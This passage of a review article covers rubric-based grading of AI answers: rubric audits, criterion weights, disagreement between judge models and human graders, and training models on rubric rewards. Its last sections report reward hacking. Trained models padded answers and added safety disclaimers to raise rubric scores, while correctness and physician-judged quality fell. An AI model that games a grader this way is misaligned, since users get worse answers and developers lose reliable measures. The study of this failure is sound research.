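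Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two give −0.2. The average ratio fell sharply when criteria became gameable, rigid or misaligned. Missing and duplicated criteria barely changed it but altered the number of criteria. Bundling made criteria look more relevant on average, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who chose rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to choose bundled ones.

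A simple statistical classifier predicted the failure from the changes in the 17 signals. On the 480 rubrics with damage to about half their criteria, it was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the failure from reading the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. It overused the label "misaligned", never identified ungrounded criteria and labeled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

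The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples and given the differences between each rubric and its undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. Claude's 56.7% accuracy also includes the 60 undamaged rubrics, which the classifier didn't have to recognize. Without them, its accuracy was about 61%. A developer auditing a new rubric has no undamaged original either, and the rubric may have several faults at once. The classifier's 75.0% is good evidence that the failures have distinguishable effects, but it doesn't show how often a real audit would find the fault.

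### How much of the score survives?

Wrong weights are harder to spot because the wording of every criterion can be sound. When RIFT moved points from essential criteria to lesser ones, 16 of the 17 signals did not react. A better check is to calculate what share of the points an answer would get if it failed the central requirement but met all the others.

In a RIFT example, a memo must recommend whether to freeze a project for external review. The rubric gives 5 points each for the right filename, one technical figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of 16 points, or 94%. In the corrected rubric, the recommendation is worth 5 of 9 points, so a memo that gets it wrong scores at most 44%.

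In the loan example, 7 of 12 points survive, or 58%, which is what answer B scored. RIFT's own formula adds the size of the penalties to the total, since an answer can also do well by avoiding errors:

$$1-\frac{5}{12+4}\approx 0.69$$

Neither figure allows for a critical criterion, which would let nothing survive if it voided the answer. RIFT measures only the weights.

The formula is also less informative for rubrics with many essential criteria, because it uses the worst case, in which an answer fails only the essential criterion with the smallest weight. With *n* essential criteria, that answer always keeps at least 1 − 1/*n* of the score. The average for the 60 expert rubrics was 0.95, which isn't necessarily alarming, since 20 equally weighted essential criteria would give the same figure. It is most useful for a rubric's author to ask how much of the score an answer would keep if it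 failed the one requirement that matters most.

RIFT also compared the experts' weights with the simulated panel's votes. It could rank the criteria by votes in 48 of the 60 rubrics. In 10 of these, the rank correlation between weights and votes was negative, so the rubric tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential. The average correlation was weak, at 0.195.

GPT-5.5 played all five members of the panel, so this finding shows that experts and a model disagree about importance, and the experts may often be right. A short rubric could also get a slightly negative correlation by chance. The criteria that the panel considered essential held 84% of the points on average, so the weights were not generally inverted. But a human expert should review the 10 rubrics again.

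### Do better weights improve the ranking?

Two experiments from 2026 appear to disagree about this. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang and colleagues argue that equal weights let minor criteria outweigh an essential one, as in the question about the capital of France, and reward the same merit several times when criteria overlap. In another of their examples, one answer explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer wins because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

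Yang and colleagues tested their weighting method on six sets of paired answers with a known preference. They changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and verdicts the same. On all six sets, the preferred answer scored higher more often with the derived weights than with equal ones, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 72.0% to 76.2%. The method has settings that they chose separately for each set, which may inflate the results slightly.

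In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, but more elaborate formulas barely improved the results. The table shows how often the preferred answer scored higher.

| How the verdicts were combined | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge: Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from importance scores of 1 to 5 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Weights combined group by group | 72.6% | 71.3% |
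| Less weight for overlapping criteria | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Both changes | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Both results can be right because the baselines differ. Yang and colleagues started from equal weights, while the simplest formula in the table already gives more points to more important criteria. Giving less weight to overlapping criteria was tested in both experiments. It beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points, but made a difference of only −1.0 to +0.3 points compared with importance scores. Rough weights probably bring most of the benefit, and refining them adds little.

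Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the formula, but their improvements to the criteria also had modest effects. In a separate test on 750 pairs, the best method for selecting criteria raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%, about what guessing would give.

Weights can change the winner only if the criteria conflict. On positive points, answer C in the loan question meets every criterion that B meets and one more, so it beats B with any positive weights. Only the order of A and B depends on the weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, analysed 30,425 comparisons in which people had judged pairs of AI answers on four qualities and then chosen an overall winner. In 78% of them, one answer was better on at least one quality and worse on none. (People's general impressions may have coloured their judgements of the separate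 qualities, which would raise this share.)

An average over all pairs therefore hides most of the effect of weights. Good and bad changes to the ranking can also cancel out. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so a wrong conclusion about a loan matters no more than a slightly clumsy summary. A small average gain is weak evidence that the weights in a particular rubric don't matter.

### Weights as value choices

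A criterion's importance also depends on what the reader values, which the text of a rubric may not settle. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a student asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two options and their cost. The other recommends a single option in no more than 12 words. Two criteria favour each answer. If the criteria about options and cost weigh 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, the first answer wins 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin, and the rubric's wording is compatible with either weighting.

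Pan and colleagues therefore say that a rubric supports a winner only if that answer wins under every set of weights the rubric allows. Let *x* be 1 for a criterion that favours the first answer, −1 for one that favours the second and 0 for a tie. The rubric supports the first answer if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i>0 \quad\text{for every allowed set of weights } w$$

In the loan question, A beats B on positive points only if the conclusion has more weight than the breached condition and the main uncertainty combined. It does with weights of 5, 2 and 2. But if the conclusion were described only as the most important criterion, the weights could also be 3, 2 and 2, and B would win.

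Judge models often resolve such conflicts without mentioning it. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on 200 constructed pairs with conflicting criteria, showing each pair in both orders and giving no rule for trade-offs. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of these it didn't state the assumption its choice required. When they instructed it to name no winner if the criteria conflicted, it never named one, but this prompt also asked for a different output format.

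Six smaller models, run without step-by-step reasoning, were given the same rule but still named a winner in 9 to 81% of conflicts. Whenever one of them chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the answer that won on more criteria, as if all the criteria had equal weight.

Numerical weights at least make the choice visible, so a lender who disagrees can change them and recalculate, but the choice still won't be right for everyone. Pan and colleagues returned to the human comparisons and let each of the four qualities carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. This decided another 2.5% of the comparisons, but 3.9% of those results contradicted the person's own overall choice, compared with 0.9% where no trade-off was necessary.

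### Rubric scores and lawyers' preferences

If a rubric captures what professionals value, its scores should rank answers roughly as professionals do. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the weighting method) tested this with 51 lawyers on 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair.

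No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so the table compares each method with the intended order of quality.

| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the percentages because pooling judgements amplifies a small, consistent advantage. Each comparison had about 17 preference judgements. If each judgement is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

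Much of the advantage of preferences over rubric scores may come from length. The answer meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a version longer than the excellent one, and lawyers judged the pairs again. The share who preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent answer would have won about 57% of the time at equal length. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, so the drop may not be purely a length bias.

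The rubrics failed instead because, about three quarters of the time, two answers of different intended quality got the same points on a criterion. The researchers examined the purpose of 84 criteria and found that most concerned completeness. If an answer written to be intermediate still includes the required content, a rubric that checks for that content will score it much like an excellent answer.

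Deductions made GPT-5.4's grading worse. It gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones but also deducted more from them, possibly because longer answers have more room for faults. It scored the excellent level above the intermediate one on only 37% of tasks with deductions, compared with 83% without them. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own scores.

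The disagreement suggests that the methods measure different things. It doesn't show which method is valid, because the intended order is only an instruction that a model followed with some success. The rubric scores may still be evidence that a memo covers the necessary points. A preference can't show this, since the better of two memos may omit something essential. But the rubric scores are poor evidence of which memo a senior lawyer would rather send to a client.

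Other researchers could reweight the published scores and see whether the rankings improve. The many ties limit how much this could help, because no weights can separate two answers that get the same verdict on every criterion.

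## Repeat grading by different judges

Weights apply to verdicts that a judge has given. Another grading may produce different verdicts, depending on whether the same judge gives the same verdicts each time, whether different judges agree with each other and with human experts, and whether rewording the rubric changes the result.

If a judge always accepts the first risk an answer mentions as "the main uncertainty" in the loan question, it will give the same verdict every time it grades that answer. A second judge that applies the same rule will agree with it, but a credit analyst may disagree with both.

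### The same judge again

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim had five judges grade a sample of answers three times. Claude Haiku 4.5, run at a setting that removes most randomness, changed its score between two runs in at most 2.2% of cases. GPT-6 Luna changed its score in 24.6% of cases when it rated news summaries from 1 to 5, and in 8.6% when it gave yes-or-no verdicts on HealthBench criteria. All the judges except Haiku were clearly more consistent on the yes-or-no verdicts, probably in part because a five-point scale leaves more room for small changes.

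### Which criteria divide two judges

In the ResearcherBench test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed more about some types of criteria than others. The table groups criteria by keyword, so one criterion can belong to several types.

| Type of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Meets a numerical threshold | 30 | 36.7% |
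| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentions something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explains something | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Compares things | 597 | 19.8% |
| Lists items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Goes into depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Each criterion counts three times, once per system, so the figure for numerical thresholds is based on only ten criteria and the figure for lists on nine. The figure for critical analysis is based on 171 criteria and is much more reliable.

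In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. Gemini was more lenient by about 11 percentage points overall. The other 148 disagreements went the opposite way, so the judges' differences can't be explained by a constant gap in leniency alone, which would raise every system's score without changing the ranking. The judges ranked the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, while random rankings would match on about 11. They agreed on the overall ranking only because averaging over the 65 questions cancels much of the noise.

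The judges also agreed least about the best system (kappa 0.40) and most about the worst (0.65). The low agreement on the best system is a problem because people mostly use benchmarks to compare the leading systems. The gap between the top two was statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini. No human expert graded the same answers, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate.

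### One prompt or many

Rao and Callison-Burch's software puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, recommend the opposite. They compared five methods:

- The judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a score.
- A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- The judge checks each item on an expert's list in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
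- A model breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Software called DSPy searches for a better prompt.

They tested these methods on four sets of answers that experts had graded: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, first with one prompt and then with separate judgements. The separate judgements used sub-criteria made by a model for the essays and harmful requests, and one call per item for the other two sets.

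| Judge | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
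| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |

Separate judgement did worse for every model on three of the four sets, so Dev and colleagues recommend a single prompt as the default. Their headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker judge models, not the other four methods.

The result is weaker evidence against rubrics like HealthBench's than it first appears. Experts gave each essay one overall score, which a sum of sub-criterion scores may not match even if the judge scores every sub-criterion correctly. For the harmful requests, three people each decided whether the reply did what was asked, so a clear case scores 0 or 3, but a sum of sub-criterion scores can easily fall in between. In addition, a model wrote these sub-criteria, and the researchers tuned their weights on 85 synthetic examples.

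The biology answers are the closest match, because experts wrote a list of 1 to 22 items for each question. On these answers, separate calls helped the three weaker models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but most of the differences are within the margin of error.

All five judges are also old models that don't reason before answering. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three newer, inexpensive judges both ways on answers from seven benchmarks. Their main conclusions about how well judges agree with each other and with people were the same both ways. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o score five qualities of argumentative essays. With separate calls, it agreed slightly more with human raters on four qualities and less on the fifth.

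Neither method is clearly more accurate in general. A tester who needs only an overall score can reasonably start with one prompt, which is cheaper, and check it against expert scores.

### What the official answer contributes

ANY-TO-BENCH, a tool released in August 2026, turns exam papers into automatically graded tests. A strong model reads each paper once to extract the questions, official answers and scoring criteria, and cheaper models then do the grading. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested whether the choice of grader matters.

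Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave six sets of answers. Lin added a set of blank answers and a set of official answers. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

Lin divided the variance of the scores on the model-written answers into three parts: differences between answers, differences in the judges' average leniency, and a remainder, which arises when particular judges favour particular answers. The share due to the answers is called the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

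$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}+\sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that it doesn't matter who grades. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between judges for 0.2%, with 4.3% left over. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones. More reasoning raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna's own answers from 0.79 to 0.93 of full marks. When Luna was the judge, more reasoning hardly changed the average score it gave but made its grades more repeatable.

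The 95.6% partly reflects the mix of questions. If every model answers an easy question correctly and a hard one badly, the difference counts as variance between answers, and judges can easily agree on it. Judges find it harder to distinguish two good answers to the same question. In the ResearcherBench test, the judges also agreed more on which questions were hard than on which system was best.

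To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with less guidance.

| What the judge received | ICC | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria while keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing both made the judges more generous and much less consistent. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer to check responses, the scores of the six answers moved much closer together.

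The judges got the extremes right, giving the empty set zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average. No human examiner graded these answers, so we don't know whether one would agree with the judges on the answers in between.

Results are more mixed in tests with human graders. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes one such test on German law exams. GPT-5's grades were closer to the human grades when it had the examiner's grading scheme than when it had the sample solution, and closest when it had both. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human grades. The scheme may have helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did because a legal question can have several right solutions, and a sample solution usually shows only one.

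### Where no official answer exists

Lin's result is no reason to drop the criteria from a rubric like HealthBench's or KWBench's. Those benchmarks have no official answers, so the judge relies on the criteria both to award points and to know what a good answer contains. Without them, the judge would have to answer each question itself, and its grades would depend on its ability to do so.

Rubric writers can make grades depend less on the choice of judge by writing the expected content into each criterion, such as the sum due and the cash held in the loan rubric. The choice of judge also mattered less in the MedHallu test when the criteria named specific facts.

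Agreement is harder to reach on the criterion "names the main uncertainty", because experienced analysts may disagree about which uncertainty that is. If the rubric writer specifies one, judges will probably agree more, but only because they are all applying the writer's opinion. A list of acceptable answers, each with a reason, would be fairer, though it would still miss good answers that nobody anticipated.

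Essays were the extreme case in Lin's experiment, where the six models' essays always scored within 0.04 of one another, even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose, and only human readers could settle which is true.

### Clearer wording, no closer to people

When judges disagree about a criterion, the obvious remedy is to make it clearer. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this on news summaries, HealthBench answers and chatbot replies that people had already graded. Han and Kim broke the rubrics into 75 small clauses and found the ones on which their five judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these without access to the human grades, using other answers on which the judges had been unanimous as examples.

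The table shows agreement before and after the rewriting. Agreement between judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two graders. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each set, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Answers | Between judges | With people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
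| HealthBench | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Chatbot replies | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

On the summaries, the judges' grades moved closer to each other but no closer to the experts' grades. The other changes were too small to count as effects under the rules Han and Kim set in advance. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the cases, so any effect would have had to be large to show up.

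As a control, Han and Kim had Opus rewrite the same number of other clauses. This hardly changed how often judges agreed with each other on the summaries, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the judges agreed with people slightly more in the control on all three sets, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

This probably happens because an unclear clause can be read in several ways, and the rewriting model picks one without any information about which the human graders meant. In the loan rubric, it might turn "names the main uncertainty" into "names an uncertainty and gives a figure for it". Judges could apply the new clause consistently, but they would then reward an answer that put a number on a trivial risk. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide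 what those clauses should mean.

### A correct explanation with the wrong verdict

Before the experiment, Han and Kim tested the judges on simple invented cases. One case tested a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In it, a user said that a clinic's directory sent patients to Desk Azure for their visit summaries, and asked where to collect one. The bad answer asked which desk the directory named and what document the user was collecting.

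Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that this answer fails because it asks follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met, adding that this meant the answer "fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also wrongly marked the criterion as met and gave no explanation.

Haiku was the most repeatable of the five judges, and here a model from another company agreed with it, so checking only repeatability and agreement between judges would have missed the error. Under a rule like KWBench's, one such error on a mandatory criterion would be enough to change a score from zero to a pass.

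### When the meaning changes and the verdict doesn't

Harmless rewording of a criterion should not affect a judge's verdict, but reversing the criterion's meaning should switch the verdict between met and not met. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. The verdict switched for only 16.8% of answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% of answers by LLaMA.

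Some unchanged verdicts may be correct. If "recommends aspirin" becomes "advises against aspirin", an answer that doesn't mention aspirin fails both. Mistral-7B, the small model that reversed the criteria, may also have made mistakes that a manual spot check missed. But the judge would look reliable only if these explanations covered most of the cases. More likely, the judge often graded the answer on a general impression instead of the criterion.

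Other edits help some judges and not others. Huynh and colleagues gave judges three sample essays and some background along with the scoring rules. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's scores moved clearly closer to the human raters' scores on all five qualities, while Llama 3.1's stayed about as close or moved further away. In Dev and colleagues' test, letting a model rewrite the whole rubric left the error on essays almost unchanged but raised the error on harmful requests from 0.10–0.15 to 0.44–0.52. A tester who changes a rubric's wording should therefore repeat the comparison with human grades, using the same judge.

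### Judges that make the same mistakes

Many testers use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out, which works only if the judges make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's study of newer judges included Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the verdicts from ordinary language models repeated its error, although the researchers had expected Jev to make different mistakes. If the errors had been independent, only about 50% would have matched.

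On all seven sets of answers graded on a scale, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human grades. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. A human rater agreed with the other raters at 0.50, so the judges shared a bias on these essays.

On most of the other sets, the human raters disagreed so much that no judge could have matched them closely. In four of the five other sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the human grade at least as well as one rater agreed with the rest. (This comparison slightly favours the judges, because their grades were compared with an average that included one more rater.) Low agreement with people is therefore evidence against a judge only if the people agree with each other.

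### Safeguards for grading legal exams

Law examiners have the same difficulty. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German law exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. Candidates can challenge their grades in court, so examiners need a procedure they can defend even when reasonable graders differ. Nagl's review proposes safeguards for using a model in such grading, including these five.

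| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A program adds up the points and converts them into a grade | Models make mistakes in arithmetic |
| The judge quotes the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the quote is in the answer | The judge may give credit for something the answer doesn't contain |
| The examiner defines fatal errors before grading | An answer can collect many points despite an error that should fail it |
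| The judge assesses later steps by the candidate's own earlier decision | One mistake may cost points several times |
| Each change to the rubric creates a new version, and all answers are regraded on the changed criteria | Candidates may be graded by different standards |

The first is cheap and has no obvious drawback, and most of the benchmarks in the earlier sections already do it.

A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the answer, but not that it means what the judge says or deserves the points. For instance, a candidate may state a rule only to reject it. If the candidate left something out, there is nothing to quote, so the judge has to give a reason instead. If a quote turns out to be wrong, the candidate should not lose points for the judge's mistake. Nagl would have the judge try again or pass the case to the examiner.

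The case for defining fatal errors comes from a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A judge model with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. KWBench's mandatory criteria address this weakness of weighted sums, but nobody has tested whether a list of fatal errors would have led the judge model to fail these three judgments. Examiners also disagree about which errors are fatal.

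The rule on follow-on errors comes from German examination law, which forbids counting the same error twice. Suppose the loan rubric also asked what the lender should do. Answer B wrongly concludes that the company can repay, so it might advise the lender to wait. B would lose points for the wrong conclusion, but its advice would count as consistent with that conclusion. A new mistake in the advice would still lose points, and the examiner would decide how much the consequences of the first error matter. This is fair in an exam that tests legal reasoning, but it would be a poor rule for a benchmark of advice that people act on, because a lender who followed B's advice would lose money even though the advice was consistent with B's conclusion.

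A defensible answer can also make a later step unnecessary. Suppose the first step is worth four points and the second six, and a candidate has a good argument for stopping after the first. Scoring the answer out of ten would penalize a valid solution, but scoring it out of four would give full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves the choice of total to the examiner, who should settle it in the rubric. No study has tested whether judge models handle such alternatives or follow-on errors correctly.

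Tracking versions of the rubric is of little use if the judge changes without notice. Nagl cites a study in which updates to a model changed its severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000, enough to fail a candidate who would have passed a week earlier. The grading record should therefore name the exact versions of both the rubric and the judge, and the examiner should repeat the comparison with human grades whenever either changes.

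## Training models on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. A criterion that rewards padding gives some answers a few undeserved points in a benchmark, but a model trained with it learns to pad its answers.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and a judge scores each one. The score is the answer's reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe the next step in a common algorithm called GRPO. It compares the reward *r* of each answer with the average of its group of *G* answers:

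$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g$$

The difference *A* is called the advantage. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely, then repeats this with other questions.

Suppose one model wrote all three answers to the loan question.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on positive points alone | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
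| Advantage | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.25 |
| Reward with the −4 penalty | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Advantage | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 |

Without the penalty, training favours answers like C. It also favours C's false sentence about the cancelled credit line, because the advantage applies to the whole answer. With the penalty, A and C get the same small push, so training still doesn't discourage the false sentence.

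The model learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group, so it learns nothing from a penalty when every answer commits the error or none does. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group, depending on the dataset and model.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In July 2025, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues published *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early test of this kind of training. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. For each of about 40,000 questions, a stronger model wrote a rubric from a reference answer, following a template with four kinds of criteria.

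| Kind | Meaning | Weight in the template | Weight in the explicit runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Without it the answer is invalid | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Strongly affects quality | 3 or 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Nice to have | 1 or 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9, for avoiding it |

Gunjal and colleagues turned these rubrics into rewards in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion and a program calculates the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

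Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat training with a judge that gave marks without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. A model trained with a judge that saw only the reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained with a judge that saw neither the rubric nor the reference answer scored 23.9%.

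The HealthBench gains are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the final answers. A model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would also have scored well. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because multiple-choice answers can be checked against a key.

### Pitfalls that punish omissions

The template requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The first wording penalizes omissions rather than false statements. One rubric concerns a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood), for whom a formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 units in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has 22 positive points and one pitfall, worth −1, for giving the full dose without mentioning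 this danger. An answer that recommends all 780 units and adds a warning would miss the points for the safe dose, but it would receive no penalty for recommending about five times that dose.

Some pitfall items, if read literally, penalize answers that avoid the mistake. One chemistry rubric assigns −1 to the criterion that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. A literal judge will mark this criterion as met when the answer avoids the wrong assumption, and deduct a point.

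These faults probably had little effect on the explicit runs, because Gunjal and colleagues replaced the template's weights and reworded the pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation". An answer then gains points for avoiding an error instead of losing them for making it. In the bicarbonate rubric, this raises the pitfall's share of the points from about 5% to 17%.

Even so, models trained with and without the pitfalls both scored 37.2% on the 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing rubrics in advance is poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make. This fits the results with planted medical errors, most of which no criterion covered.

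### Why training finds the weak points

A weighted sum awards points for a criterion according to its weight, regardless of how easy it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of two equally weighted criteria, one for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care and one for including a reminder to drink water. The model can raise its reward more easily by adding the reminder, since the decision requires clinical reasoning it may not have.

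After training on such rewards, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 32.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, up from 26.6. But its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria check, for instance, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

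Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since cutting the answers by 42% left the second score about where it was.

The training data encourage long answers. *RubricHub* supplies about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and many developers train on them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 12,956 of the RubricHub criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something hold 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward it for avoiding something hold 8.6%. The table also shows how much of each category Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct satisfied before and after training on medical questions.

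| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement is present | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items is present | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something forbidden is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
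| The answer has no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest gain was in disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The gain was much smaller for specific statements, which require medical knowledge, even though they carry half the weight.

HealthBench is more balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on avoiding things, partly because of its penalties.

### More complete answers with more errors

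Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models compare the trained model's answers with those of the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. After training, the answers were nearly three times as long. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell by about one point.

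The lower correctness rating may reflect a larger number of claims rather than a higher error rate. The judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of errors, so an answer with three times as many claims would score lower even if the error rate stayed the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues counted claims, answers that met more of the presence criteria had more incorrect claims but not a higher error rate. Even at the same error rate, a patient who acts on an answer with more errors is worse off.

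The quality of the training judge matters too. These results come from a run with a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Every 25 steps, they measured how much of the model's newly earned credit all three strong judges rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

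About a third of the wrongly credited criteria combined several requirements, and the answer met only some of them. Bundled criteria like those in the RIFT audit can therefore cause grading errors. Splitting them would remove one way for a model to earn undeserved reward, but even with a better judge, the overall rating still fell, by about half as much.

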